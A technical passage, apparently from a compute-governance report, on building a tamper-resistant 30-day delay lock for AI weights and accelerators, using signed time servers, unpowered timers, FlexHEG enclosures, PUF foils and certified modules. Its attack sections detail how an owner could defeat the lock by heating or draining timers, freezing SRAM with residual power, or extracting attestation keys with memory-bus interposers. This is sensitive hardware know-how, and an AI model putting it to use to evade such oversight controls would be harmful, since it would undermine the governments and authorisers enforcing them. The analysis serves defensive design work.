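| Time signed by several outside servers | Yes | Only with the help of enough servers | Yes |

Signed time from outside servers is the best choice because it meets all three requirements without a new kind of chip. Five organisations could each run a time server, and the gate would hold all five public keys.

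1. At the request, the gate sends out the hash of the encrypted weights and the machine's identity. At least three servers sign them with the date.
2. The developer keeps the signed messages on any disk. Changing them would break the signatures, and a power cut does them no harm.
3. After 30 days, the gate sends a new nonce. At least three servers sign the nonce and the date, and confirm that the authorisers have not cancelled the request.
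4. The gate subtracts the latest starting date from the earliest finishing date. If the difference is at least 30 days and the machine passes attestation, it releases the key.

If at most two servers are dishonest, any three include an honest one. The latest starting date is therefore no earlier than the true start, and the earliest finishing date is no later than the true finish, so the measured wait is never longer than the true wait. The gate can also still open when two servers are offline.

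Well-maintained servers agree to within a second, so a margin of one minute can replace the 12 hours in the specification. Power cuts also no longer restart the wait, which reduces the average wait from about 35 days to 30, given the 1% daily chance of failure assumed earlier.

The lock could still open early if three servers signed a false date because someone had coerced their operators or stolen their keys. To guard against this, a designer can add a sealed real-time clock and require both the clock and the signed dates to show that 30 days have passed. If the clock's battery failed, its 30-day count would have to start again, even though the signed dates had survived.

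## Measuring the wait without power

An *unpowered timer* might keep the 30-day wait from restarting when a sealed clock's battery fails. It is a device whose physical state changes predictably without power, so someone can later work out how long the power was off. Most of the research comes from engineers who build small sensors and contactless cards without batteries. These devices lose power many times a day, and their ordinary clocks stop each time.

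An unpowered timer only supplies evidence of how much time has passed. It can't hold a lock shut, so a powered gate must read the evidence and act on it.

1. While the power is on, the gate puts the timer into a known starting state, for example by charging a capacitor to three volts.
2. The power goes off and the state decays.
3. When the power returns, the gate measures what is left.
4. The gate looks up the measurement in a table, which somebody made earlier by timing the same kind of device, and adjusts for temperature.
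5. The gate adds the result to the time it had already counted, saves the total and restarts the timer.

An owner who can change the table, the saved total or the gate's firmware can bypass the delay without touching the timer. Saving the total is essential for timers that run on stored charge, because switching the machine on recharges them and erases their record of the time elapsed.

### Memory that fades

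SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, needs power to keep its contents. It doesn't lose them at once when the power goes off, because capacitors that steady the chip's supply still hold some charge. *TARDIS* (Rahmati, Salajegheh et al., 2012) uses this delay to make a timer that needs only new software.

Each SRAM cell stores one bit and needs a minimum voltage to keep it, typically between 50 and 250 millivolts. This minimum varies from cell to cell because of small manufacturing differences, so the cells lose their bits one after another as the voltage falls. When the power returns, each cell that lost its bit settles into the state it tends towards, either one or zero. The software fills the memory with ones before the power goes off and counts the zeros after it returns. About half of the cells tend towards one, so the count stops rising at around 50% of the cells.

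Rahmati and colleagues tested a small microcontroller with 256 bytes of SRAM in a temperature-controlled chamber. With a 10-microfarad (µF) capacitor at 26 °C, no bits changed in the first 175 seconds, and every bit that could change had done so by 225 seconds. The number of changed bits can therefore be used to estimate the elapsed time only between 175 and 225 seconds. Outside that range, it shows only whether the elapsed time was shorter or longer.

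The supply voltage falls at a rate of *I*/*C*, where *I* is the current the chip draws and *C* is the capacitance, so a larger capacitor makes the timer run longer. For the larger capacitors, the team calculated the times from recorded voltages.

| Added capacitor | First bits lost after | Last bits lost after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| 10 µF | 2.9 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
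| 100 µF | 19 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 1,000 µF | 3.3 hours | 5.9 hours |
| 10,000 µF | 1.7 days | More than 2.3 days (test interrupted) |

*TARDIS* reports more than two hours for a 100 µF capacitor, but its measurements support only 33 minutes. The memory faded much sooner in complete devices than in the bare chip. On five contactless tags with 10 µF capacitors, it had faded completely after 12 seconds on average. Hester, Tobias and colleagues (2016), in *Persistent Clocks for Batteryless Sensing Devices*, report 146 seconds for a similar tag with a 100 µF capacitor.

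A counter can chain short waits into a long one. In an example from Rahmati and colleagues, a tag starts with a count of 1,000. Each time it powers up, it checks whether its ten-second timer has run out. If so, it subtracts one from the count and refills the memory with ones. The tag responds normally once the count reaches zero, after at least 2 hours and 47 minutes.

Someone has to keep switching the tag on and off, because a tag left alone for a week completes only one step. A missed step only makes the wait longer, so the minimum wait still holds. A 30-day wait would need 259,200 ten-second steps, each with a write to permanent memory, which wears out. With the 10,000 µF capacitor, 19 steps would be enough. Chaining doesn't average out an error that affects every step, so if heat shortens each step by 10%, the whole wait is 10% shorter.

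Warming an SRAM chip from 28 °C to 50 °C cut its fading time by about 80%. If each degree shortens the time by an equal percentage, the figure is about 7% per degree. Hester and colleagues put the error of these microcontrollers' temperature sensors at 3 °C, which would make the estimated time wrong by roughly 20%, compared with the 1.6% that the 30-day specification allows.

SRAM timers are better suited to coarse decisions about short waits. Rahmati and colleagues built a tag that imitates a credit card and sounds a buzzer if someone reads it twice in quick succession. The tag has no battery or clock, and it needs only one bit of information, whether the timer has run out.

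### A capacitor that drains through a resistor

Hester and colleagues built a timer from a dedicated capacitor, a diode and two resistors. The microcontroller charges the capacitor while the power is on. When the power fails, the charge drains through one of the resistors, and the remaining voltage shows how long the machine was off:

*t* = *RC* ln(*V*<sub>0</sub>/*V*)

Here *R* is the resistance, *C* the capacitance, *V*<sub>0</sub> the starting voltage and *V* the voltage when the power returns. A capacitor of 0.1 µF and a resistor of 100 million ohms give an *RC* of ten seconds, so if the voltage has fallen from 3 V to 1.1 V, ten seconds have passed.

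The timer becomes less precise as it runs down. The circuit in these tests measured voltage in steps of about 3 millivolts. In this example, one step corresponds to about 0.03 seconds at 1.1 V, but to 1.5 seconds after 50 seconds, when the voltage has fallen to 20 millivolts. After 69 seconds, the voltage is down to a single step, and the timer can't measure a longer wait.

To test the timer, Hester and colleagues switched a microcontroller off for every whole number of seconds up to 40, seven times each. The average error stayed below 10%. Temperature made a difference of at most 0.2% across the five temperatures they tried, because a resistor sets the rate of discharge and they chose a capacitor with heat-stable insulation.

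Ageing is a bigger problem. *Magnetic Tunnel Junctions for Timekeeping in Intermittent Computing Systems* (Maruszewski, Duffee et al., 2026) cites research in which repeated charging cut capacitance by as much as half within a year. A capacitor that has lost capacitance drains faster, so a gate using the original table overestimates how much time has passed. With 20% of the capacitance gone, a 30-day wait would end after 24 days, and with half gone, after 15. This rate of ageing applies to sensors that charge and discharge thousands of times a day. A lock that charged its capacitor once a month would probably age much more slowly, but it would still need recalibration or a margin.

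Maruszewski and colleagues calculate that measuring seven days would require a 14.6-millifarad capacitor, far too big for a tiny sensor. Measuring thirty days would require about 63 millifarads, which would fit easily in a server.

A server also has room for a capacitor large enough to power a crystal clock, which would keep far better time than a draining capacitor for as long as the charge lasted. Hester and colleagues tried this on a small scale and kept a clock chip running for up to 19 seconds after a power loss. A one-farad capacitor that falls from 3 V to 1.5 V releases 1.5 coulombs, enough to run a clock that draws half a microamp for about 35 days. Large capacitors also leak, sometimes by more than such a clock draws, so the clock could stop much sooner.

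### Electrons that tunnel through insulation

Flash memory stores data as electric charge on a *floating gate*, a tiny piece of conducting silicon surrounded by insulation. The charge normally stays there for years, but if the insulation is thin enough and the voltage across it high enough, single electrons get through by a quantum effect called *Fowler-Nordheim tunnelling*. *A Self-powered Analog Sensor-data-logging Device based on Fowler-Nordheim Dynamical Systems* (Mehta, Aono and Chakrabartty, 2020) explains that each electron that crosses weakens the electric field, so the next takes longer. A timer based on this effect slows down as it runs, which lets a small charge last a long time. WashU's *Quantum tunneling pushes the limits of self-powered sensors* says that 50 million electrons can keep such a sensor running for more than a year, an average of fewer than two electrons a second.

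Rahman, Zhou and Chakrabartty (2021), in *SPoTKD*, give an equation for the floating gate's voltage after a time *t*:

*V*(*t*) = *k* / ln(*p*<sub>1</sub>*t* + *p*<sub>0</sub>)

The constant *k* depends on the material and thickness of the insulation. The starting voltage *V*<sub>0</sub> fixes *p*<sub>0</sub>, which equals e<sup>*k*/*V*<sub>0</sub></sup>, and the device's area, capacitance and insulation fix *p*<sub>1</sub>. Solving for time gives:

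*t* = (e<sup>*k*/*V*</sup> − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / *p*<sub>1</sub>

The voltage is inside an exponential, so a small percentage error in measuring it causes a percentage error in the time at least *k*/*V* times as large. If *k*/*V* were 30, for example, a 0.5% error in the voltage reading would make the time wrong by at least 15%.

Rahman and colleagues report, from their group's earlier work, that a model of their timer matched real timers to within 0.5% for more than a year. No other type of unpowered timer described here has a hardware record nearly as long. But the 0.5% describes how closely the model matched the timer's behaviour, and a designer needs the error in days. The group reads the timer through a transistor whose current changes much more steeply than the voltage. The error in time could be well within the lock's limit if the 0.5% refers to that current, but far outside it if the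 0.5% refers to the voltage.

*SPoTKD* is a scheme for agreeing on secret keys that relies on nobody being able to run a physical timer backwards. A server's operator programs many identical chips, each with a large set of timers, and keeps the starting values secret. A user reads some of the timers to make a key, waits, and then announces which timers they read and when. The operator can calculate what those timers showed when the user read them. An eavesdropper with an identical chip can only read those timers later, when their values have changed. Rahman and colleagues tested the key exchange in simulation but had not yet built the circuit that would destroy each timer's state after one reading.

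For a 30-day lock, an authoriser could program the timers with secret starting values before delivering the machine. After the wait, the machine would send its readings to the authoriser, who would calculate the elapsed time, so altering the table in the gate would not help the owner. The owner could still falsify the readings in transit unless the chip signed them.

Using several timers also helps reveal tampering. When the group fed outside energy into two of three matched timers, those two no longer matched the third. A gate could reject any set of timers whose readings differed, but it would probably not detect a heater that warmed them all equally, because matched timers would speed up together. Mehta and colleagues use a matched pair in their sensor so that changes in the surroundings affect both timers and cancel out.

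### Magnets that flip at random

A *magnetic tunnel junction* is a memory cell made of two magnetic layers separated by a thin insulator. One layer's magnetization is fixed, and the other's can point in the same direction or the opposite one. The cell's resistance is more than twice as high when the directions are opposite, so a circuit can read the stored bit by measuring resistance.

FLINT, a timer that Maruszewski and colleagues presented in 2026, uses magnetic memory cells designed to flip at a known average rate, whereas ordinary magnetic memory is designed not to flip by accident. Before the power fails, a pulse of current sets every cell in an array of 16,384 to the high-resistance state. Heat then flips cells at random until about half are in each state. No one can predict when a given cell will flip, but the resistance of the whole array falls along a smooth curve. The average time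 before a cell flips is called the *dwell time*.

An array is useful for up to about twice its dwell time, after which it is too close to an even split. FLINT therefore combines four arrays, with dwell times of 9.7, 26.5, 72 and 196 seconds, and gives more weight to the faster arrays while they are still informative. Together, the arrays measured waits of up to 938 seconds, or nearly 16 minutes, with an average error of no more than 10%.

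That result comes from simulation. The simulated decay matched measurements from 21 real junctions, with dwell times of about 10 seconds and 25 milliseconds, for about the first 20 seconds. After that, random variation among so few devices obscured the decay curve.

Longer dwell times need cells that are harder to flip, but not a larger array or more energy. In further simulations, Maruszewski and colleagues measured a 12-hour gap with an average error of 2.2% and a seven-day gap with 2.3%. The seven-day figure is close to the 1.6% that the 30-day lock allows, but an average doesn't show how bad the worst device might be, and an owner with many machines could look for the one whose timer ran fastest. In one simulated use, monitoring refrigerated goods, 19 of 20 simulated devices made no mistakes at the default setting, and the other failed to flag spoiled shipments.

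Calibration would also be slow. The team recommends timing at least five to ten complete runs to make each array's lookup table. Five consecutive runs of a 30-day timer would take five months. The manufacturer could speed up the runs with heat, but would then need to know exactly how heat changes the dwell time.

### What ten degrees does to a 30-day timer

The dwell time of a magnetic cell follows the equation

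τ = τ<sub>0</sub> e<sup>*E*/*kT*</sup>

where *E* is the energy barrier that the cell must cross to flip, *T* is the temperature in kelvin, and this *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The short time τ<sub>0</sub> is about one nanosecond, the value that FLINT's published dwell times imply.

For a dwell time of 30 days at 300 K (27 °C), *E*/*kT* has to be ln(2,592,000 / 10<sup>−9</sup>), or 35.5. If the barrier stays the same and only the temperature changes, the equation gives these dwell times:

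| Temperature | Dwell time |
|---|---|
| 290 K (17 °C) | 102 days |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 30 days |
| 301 K (28 °C) | 26.7 days |
| 310 K (37 °C) | 9.5 days |
| 330 K (57 °C) | 29 hours |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 4.5 hours |

These figures describe decay in an idealised cell, and nobody has measured them in a real 30-day timer. They assume that the gate uses a table made at 300 K and ignores the temperature. An owner could then warm the timer to 77 °C, which busy chips can reach, and make 30 days appear to pass in an afternoon.

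FLINT corrects for this by multiplying the raw estimate by

e<sup>*B*(1/*T*<sub>op</sub> − 1/*T*<sub>cal</sub>)</sup>

where *T*<sub>cal</sub> is the temperature during calibration, *T*<sub>op</sub> is the operating temperature, and *B* is the energy barrier divided by Boltzmann's constant, here about 10,650 K. If the timer spent the whole outage at 310 K, the array would appear 30 days old after 9.5 days. The formula multiplies 30 days by 0.318 and gives 9.5 days, the right answer. In simulation, the correction kept FLINT's error under 10% for temperatures up to 20 degrees above or below normal, within the range that the arrays could still measure.

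Keeping a 30-day timer accurate to within 1.6% would require knowing its temperature to within about 0.14 °C. Maruszewski and colleagues cite an on-chip sensor with an error of up to 0.21 °C, which would shift the time estimate by up to about 2.5%.

The formula also needs a single temperature for the whole outage, but the gate can measure the temperature only before the power fails and after it returns. Even an accurate average wouldn't be enough, because warming speeds up the array's aging much more than an equal amount of cooling slows it. If the timer spends half its time at 290 K and half at 310 K, the average is 300 K and the formula makes no correction, but the array appears 30 days old after only about 17.5 days.

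A thermometer that kept recording during the outage would solve this, but it would need a battery, and the same battery could run an ordinary clock.

### How an owner could falsify the reading

As with a powered clock, the harmful direction of error depends on whether the timer enforces a minimum wait or an expiry.

| What the owner does | What the timer shows | Minimum wait | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
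| Heats it | Too much time | Opens early | Ends early |
| Cools it | Too little time | Opens late | Lasts too long |
| Drains its charge | Too much time | Opens early | Ends early |
| Keeps a small voltage on it | Too little time | Opens late | Lasts too long |
| Restarts it from the beginning | No time | Starts again | Starts again |
| Starts it in a partly decayed state | Too much time | Opens early | Ends early |

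**Heating and cooling.** The TARDIS software records the chip's temperature and reports an error if it changes unexpectedly. Rahmati and colleagues point out that an attacker could heat the chip during the outage and return it to its original temperature before switching it on. They suggest a thermal fuse, which needs no power and changes permanently if it gets too hot. But the fuse has to tolerate normal working temperatures. If the fuse in the idealised 30-day timer tripped just above 330 K, an owner could hold the timer at 330 K and complete the wait in a little over a day.

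An attacker can delay an expiry by cooling the timer. A magnetic timer's dwell time of seven days at 300 K would rise to about 23 days at 290 K. In a household freezer at −18 °C, it would be nearly eight years, if the equation holds that far.

**Draining the charge.** Hester and colleagues acknowledge that someone with physical access could remove their capacitor or change its voltage, but they expect this to be expensive and difficult to repeat on hundreds of devices. That difficulty somewhat protects a delay on computation, but a delay on weights may fail as soon as the owner defeats one lock.

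SRAM timers have the same weakness. Rahmati and colleagues note that connecting the supply to ground, instead of leaving it disconnected, makes the memory fade at least ten times faster. Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann show how precisely someone can control the fading in *On the Effectiveness of the Remanence Decay Side-Channel to Clone Memory-based PUFs*. They wanted to copy the secret fingerprint that some chips derive from SRAM, which required fading the memory a few bits at a time.

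The researchers wrote ones to the SRAM in two purpose-built chips, held the supply at zero volts for a set interval, and then read the memory back. They tested 1,000 intervals of up to two milliseconds, ten times each, using a pulse generator that could set the interval to within five nanoseconds. The stored data faded smoothly and reliably, and was completely gone after two milliseconds.

A gate could treat a completely faded timer as broken and accept only a partly faded one. This rule makes sense for any unpowered timer used to enforce a minimum wait, because a broken timer otherwise looks exactly like one that has finished. The rule would stop an owner who pulled out the capacitor, but not one who had the equipment that Oren and colleagues used, because that owner could stop the fading at whatever point the gate accepts.

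**Residual power.** A voltage too low to start the chip can still preserve its memory, which freezes the timer. Rahmati and colleagues thought this would be hard to do to a contactless tag, because the power a tag picks up from a radio reader varies with distance. It would be much easier in a data centre, where the owner can connect a wire. The microcontroller they tested shuts down below 1.4 V, and SRAM cells typically need no more than 0.25 V to keep their contents, so a steady supply anywhere between those values should freeze the timer. Tunnelling and magnetic timers don't depend on the chip's supply in this way.

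**Restarting.** If the gate relies only on the timer, restarting the timer also restarts a minimum wait and renews an expiring permission. The gate's saved total prevents this if the owner can't alter it. But the gate must also control how the timer starts. Software that can write to the SRAM can fill it with zeros and make the timer look finished immediately. With a tunnelling timer, an owner who could use the circuit that programs the first charge might set the voltage expected on day 30. The manufacturer would have to disable that circuit or keep it under the gate's control.

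A strong magnet might also scramble or reset a magnetic timer's array of junctions. Maruszewski and colleagues mention that similar junctions can serve as magnetic field sensors. They didn't test the timer against an attacker.

Using two kinds of timer would make several of these attacks harder. A gate could combine a magnetic array with a capacitor and resistor, and accept the shorter of the two times. Heat speeds up the magnetic array but barely affects the capacitor, and draining the capacitor doesn't change the array. The owner would have to falsify both timers during the same outage and make them agree.

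### How far these timers are from a 30-day lock

| Timer | Longest result with real hardware | Longest simulated or calculated result | Main obstacle to a 30-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | Minutes, from direct tests of the memory | More than 2.3 days, calculated from recorded voltages | Heat, and anyone who controls the supply |
| Capacitor and resistor | 40 seconds with under 10% average error | Seven days, with a 14.6-millifarad capacitor | Ageing, and anyone who can reach the capacitor |
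| Tunnelling | More than a year | Not needed | No stated error in days; control of the starting charge |
| Magnetic junctions | Single devices with dwell times of about 10 seconds | Seven days with 2.3% average error | Temperature during the outage |

Only the tunnelling timer has run for long enough in hardware. None of these experiments involved an accelerator or a gate that released a key. A single-query search of recent preprints in December 2026 found no demonstration that ran longer, and no unpowered timer that anyone had tested for weeks against an owner trying to falsify it, but the search could easily have missed one.

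A more realistic use for these timers is to measure short gaps in a powered clock's record. Suppose the sealed clock in the 30-day lock stops for two days while someone replaces its battery, and the gate has safely saved the clock's count. An unpowered timer with an error of up to 10% might show anything from 1.8 to 2.2 days. To avoid crediting too much time, the gate divides the reading by 1.1. The owner is then credited with at least 1.6 days and loses at most about nine hours.

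The gate could also ignore the time it spent without power and resume from the saved count, which would add two days to the wait. This is safer, because an attacker then can't shorten the wait by heating or draining the timer. For a minimum wait, an unpowered timer saves the owner some inconvenience but gives an attacker something new to falsify, so most designers should leave it out.

An expiry, however, has to count time during an outage, because otherwise an owner could keep a permission alive by switching the machine off. An unpowered timer can do this, unlike a saved count. Its most likely failures are also safe, since an overheated or broken timer shows too much time and ends the permission early. The designer still has to prevent cooling, residual power and unauthorised restarts. A magnetic or tunnelling timer avoids the residual power problem. To guard against cooling, the gate can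 refuse to renew a permission if the machine is unusually cold when it starts, though an owner could get round this by warming it up first.

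## Protecting the timer, the key and the gate from tampering

An owner who can open a machine's case can fit a faster clock crystal, drain a timer's capacitor or read a key as it travels along a wire. The 30-day specification requires the machine to erase its copy of the key when the lock detects tampering. The lock therefore needs sensors around it and enough time and power to respond to them.

### Resistant, evident and responsive

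*Tamper-resistant* hardware costs more to attack than some attackers can afford. *Tamper-evident* hardware lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has interfered with it. *Tamper-responsive* hardware responds to interference automatically, for instance by erasing its keys. O'Gara and colleagues reserve "tamper-proof" for hardware that no relevant attacker has the skill or money to defeat, so whether the term applies depends on the attackers as well as the hardware.

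| Property | Value with regular inspections | Value without inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-resistant | Slows an attack, so inspectors may arrive before it has reached many chips | Stops attackers with small budgets and slows the rest |
| Tamper-evident | Deters an owner who fears discovery | None |
| Tamper-responsive | Protects the key, and leaves a dead chip for inspectors to find | Protects the key, if the sensors react in time |

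Evidence of tampering usually comes too late to protect weights. If an owner breaks a seal on day 3 and copies the key, an inspector who arrives on day 20 can only report that the delay failed. Petrie and colleagues therefore limit tamper evidence to cases where inspectors can reach the chips and nobody needs to prevent misuse immediately. A delay on computation fits those conditions better than a delay on access to weights. If the owner unlocks a chip on day 3, it can do at most 17 days of forbidden work before the inspector arrives, and the inspector can still take it away.

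### Who attacks, and how many chips they need

Protections that would stop a thief may not stop a government. In *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe several kinds of attacker, who differ in their resources and in how much they fear discovery.

| Attacker | People and access | How many chips they might alter |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider or rogue employee who wants the weights | Brief access to a machine, or a break-in over the network | One may be enough |
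| A developer evading its own country's rules | Owns the machines, but can trust only a few staff with the secret | A few that it could report as lost |
| A state secretly breaking a treaty | Perhaps hundreds of specialists, some of whom may have helped to design the lock | As many as it can hide from inspectors and foreign intelligence |
| A state openly breaking a treaty | Perhaps thousands of experts with no need to hide | Its whole fleet, if the method is cheap to repeat |

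A company may be able to keep a bigger secret than the second row suggests. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions fraud, which involved dozens of employees.

An attacker may need to break only one machine to get a model's weights early, but has to unlock thousands to escape a delay on computation. Suppose working out an attack costs $20 million, each attempt costs $50,000 in laboratory time, and half of all attempts destroy the chip. Unlocking one chip would take two attempts on average and cost about $20.1 million. Unlocking 10,000 would take about 20,000 attempts, cost $1.02 billion and destroy another 10,000 chips. With ten laboratories each making one attempt a day, the work would take five and a half years.

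The same enclosure can be strong enough to delay computation but too weak to delay access to weights. A developer whose model cost hundreds of millions of dollars might pay $20 million to unlock its weights a month early, but no developer would spend five years unlocking chips to avoid a 30-day wait.

This reasoning fails if the first attack produces something reusable, such as a firmware flaw or a stolen signing key. Attack costs also fall over time. O'Gara and colleagues note that electron microscopes and focused ion beams, which can image and alter a finished chip, are getting cheaper.

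### The FlexHEG enclosure and processor

FlexHEG is the most detailed public proposal for protecting an accelerator against its owner. It has two main parts, which Petrie and Aarne keep separate so that different parties can design and make them. The *guarantee processor* is a small computer that monitors the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules. The *secure enclosure* surrounds the processor, the accelerator and the wiring between them. To enforce a time delay, the guarantee processor would contain the clock and the gate, and would accept new rules only if enough authorised parties had signed them.

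The guarantee processor needs a way to stop the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne favour an *interlock*, a component on the only path by which data and instructions reach the accelerator. A plug-in module elsewhere on the board would be easier to fit, but an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

One suggestion is to put the interlock on the network card, which is convenient because data-centre operators can already replace the card with their own. However, in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 accelerators communicate over separate links that bypass the network card. An interlock on the card could stop a training run that spans many racks, but an owner might still be able to use the accelerators within one rack during the delay.

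The enclosure wall contains a fine conducting track that folds back and forth across the whole surface. A circuit measures the track's capacitance or resistance, either of which changes if someone drills through the wall. Another method uses radio waves broadcast inside the enclosure and detects changes in their reflections, though the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite had been tested only against metal probes. Further sensors would detect lasers, radiation, sudden voltage changes and unusual temperatures, including the heating that speeds up some unpowered timers.

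Erasing the key is the right response to tampering when the delay is on weights, but when the delay is on computation, it may leave a working accelerator, so the enclosure has to disable the chip itself. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to do this: a voltage surge from charged capacitors, a thin layer of reactive material that burns the chip, or *antifuses*, tiny links that a voltage pulse joins permanently. Manufacturers could add the capacitors to existing designs, but antifuses spread through the chip would require a new design. With any of these methods, a false alarm would destroy a working accelerator, as a failed battery would in the fail-safe described earlier.

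Heat is the main unsolved engineering problem. Petrie and colleagues calculated that if an 820-square-millimetre chip gave off 700 watts through a copper wall two centimetres thick, it would be about 42 °C hotter than the outside. At 1,200 watts, the output of Nvidia's B200, a chip of the same area would be 73 °C hotter, although the B200 spreads its heat over a larger area. A thinner wall would conduct heat better but leave less room for sensors. The alternatives are to pass air through a metal foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, or to seal a loop of coolant inside and transfer its heat at the wall.

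A larger enclosure is easier to build, since it could be a standard rack with ordinary cooling inside, but an attacker who opens it gets all its accelerators at once. Someone also has to open it for repairs. Meta's training run for Llama 3 used 16,000 H100s and had 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. If about 360 interruptions were hardware faults, a sealed rack of 72 accelerators would have about 11 a year at the same rate. A restart may clear many of these, and spare accelerators inside the rack could cover some of the rest.

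The position of the wall also determines how much data needs encryption, because an attacker can tap any wire outside it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption would take work equal to about 0.5% of an H100's computing power for its connection to the rest of its machine, about 3% for its links to neighbouring accelerators, and about 11% for its memory traffic.

Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure would take two to ten person-years to develop and could be ready for use in one to three years. They think an open design for the guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. They give no estimate for an enclosure that could withstand a state acting openly, and suggest that governments with classified knowledge may be better able to judge whether one is feasible. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues said it was unclear whether states could break the best existing enclosures. By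 April 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought that states probably could, though the cost per device was hard to estimate.

### Tampering while the power is off

Tamper sensors need electricity, so an attacker could unplug the machine before drilling into it. The lock therefore has to be secure in storage and in transit as well as in a running data centre.

The older solution is a battery that powers both the sensors and the memory holding the key, so a cut wire or a flat battery erases the key. The battery has to last from the factory until someone scraps the machine, including any months in a warehouse.

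The newer solution is to derive the key from the enclosure itself. *B-TREPID* (2018), a design by Immler and colleagues, wraps the circuit board in a foil containing a mesh of electrodes. Small manufacturing differences give each foil a unique pattern of capacitances, which makes it a *physical unclonable function* (PUF), a kind of fingerprint that nobody can deliberately copy.

1. At the factory, a circuit inside the foil measures the capacitances and turns them into a key. The circuit encrypts the device's secrets with that key and then forgets it.
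2. While the power is off, the key isn't stored anywhere. It exists only as the physical shape of the foil.
3. When the power returns, the circuit measures the foil again, recreates the key and decrypts the secrets.
4. If someone has drilled through the foil in the meantime, the measurements are different, the circuit produces a wrong key and the secrets stay encrypted.
5. While the device is running, faster sensors take over, because the key is now in memory.

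A later design, *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, replaces the foil with a batteryless cover.

The circuit has to tolerate changes caused by noise, heat and ageing but still detect drilling. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this a "dilemma". An error-correcting code repairs small differences between measurements, so that fewer than one in a million, or even one in a billion, attempts fail to produce the right key. But the code can also correct the changes caused by a small enough hole, which helps an attacker.

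Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, calculated how much foil is needed. They assume that breaking in destroys some of the measurements and that the attacker reads the rest. The security target is that the attacker must still try about 2<sup>128</sup> keys, far too many for any computer. In a practical scenario where each measurement falls into one of eight levels, meeting this target requires at least 459 measured capacitances, or cells. With 1,400 cells, the target can be met if the break-in destroys 18% of the measurements, or 36% when the attacker can measure the raw analogue values. They also proved that earlier schemes either fell short of the required security or leaked information about the key through their stored error-correction data.

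A batteryless envelope suits a delay on weights. It also works well with the earlier recommendation to use signed time from outside servers, because that design needs no local clock. Combining the two could produce a lock that needs no battery, though nobody appears to have built one.

Foil that destroys the key when torn is less suited to a delay on computation, because the accelerator remains intact. The manufacturer could encrypt firmware that the accelerator needs, so that losing the key would make the chip useless. Petrie and Aarne point out that a sophisticated attacker would need to obtain that firmware only once, perhaps from a single employee of the manufacturer, to make every disabled chip work again.

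### The record of certified modules

Banks and governments already keep keys in tamper-responsive modules. The US standard for these modules, FIPS 140, has four levels, and the highest sets the strictest requirements for resisting physical attacks. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with a level 4 rating, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though someone had broken an older IBM module.

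That record is good, but it is limited evidence because the makers publish little about their physical defences, and a government that had found a way in would probably keep it secret. An enclosure also can't detect an attack that uses only permitted commands, such as the one described earlier that sends billions of RSA queries to a module.

A certified module is still the best existing place for the key and the gate during a 30-day wait, if the authorisers can install and control its release rule. The module gives off little heat and doesn't need the fast connections that an accelerator does. But after the wait, the key has to move from the module to the machine that will run the model.

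### Cheap attacks on confidential computing

That machine would normally protect the key with confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts the memory of protected programs. In 2025 and 2026 researchers broke this protection on current servers with inexpensive equipment. Each attack places a small circuit board, called an *interposer*, between the server's memory and its motherboard.

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Access needed | Products affected | Makers' replies |
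|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Intel and AMD servers with older DDR4 memory | Intel: outside the scope of its protection |
| WireTap (2025) | Up to $1,000 | Physical access | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Under $1,000 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory; Nvidia's attestation as a result | Intel: out of scope; AMD: no fix planned |
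| DDRop (September 2026) | Under $200 | Brief physical access and control of the server's software | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory, AMD's less severely | Both: outside their threat models |

The costs come from KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM; Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025); the TEE.fail team; and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) compare their figure with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of equipment. Their version needs only second-hand parts and simple tools. The attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

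An outsider would struggle to get physical access and control of the software, but the owner of a data centre already has both. Neither Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) nor AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) disputes the results.

The TEE.fail attack affects Nvidia's accelerators through the processor beside them. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the company's attestation service checks the accelerator's report together with measurements from the Intel or AMD processor. Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel processor's attestation key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign false reports for any machine. They also presented another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and ran unprotected work that appeared to be protected.

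How this affects a 30-day delay depends on where the key is kept during the wait. If a protected program on the developer's server holds the key and counts the days, the developer may be able to extract the key on the first day. If a certified module or the authorisers' own server holds it, the wait still lasts 30 days. After that, however, a developer with a forged attestation could receive the key outside any protected program and copy the weights freely, which would defeat the rule that only one machine may run the model.

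No software update will fix the underlying weakness. The processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time, so an observer can learn from repetitions. They also don't check that the data they read back is the latest version, a gap that *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits. Intel's older protection for desktop processors resisted attacks based on repetition because its encryption changed with every write. Intel dropped this on servers while increasing the protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes isn't realistic.

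*TEE Anchor* instead proposes that the organisation hosting a machine should vouch for it. Chuang and colleagues describe similar measures that some services are adopting, such as releasing secrets only to listed processors in known, secure buildings. These measures work well for a customer who trusts the host. If the host is the developer the delay is supposed to bind, its assurance is worthless, so an authoriser or inspector would have to seal the machine and vouch for it.

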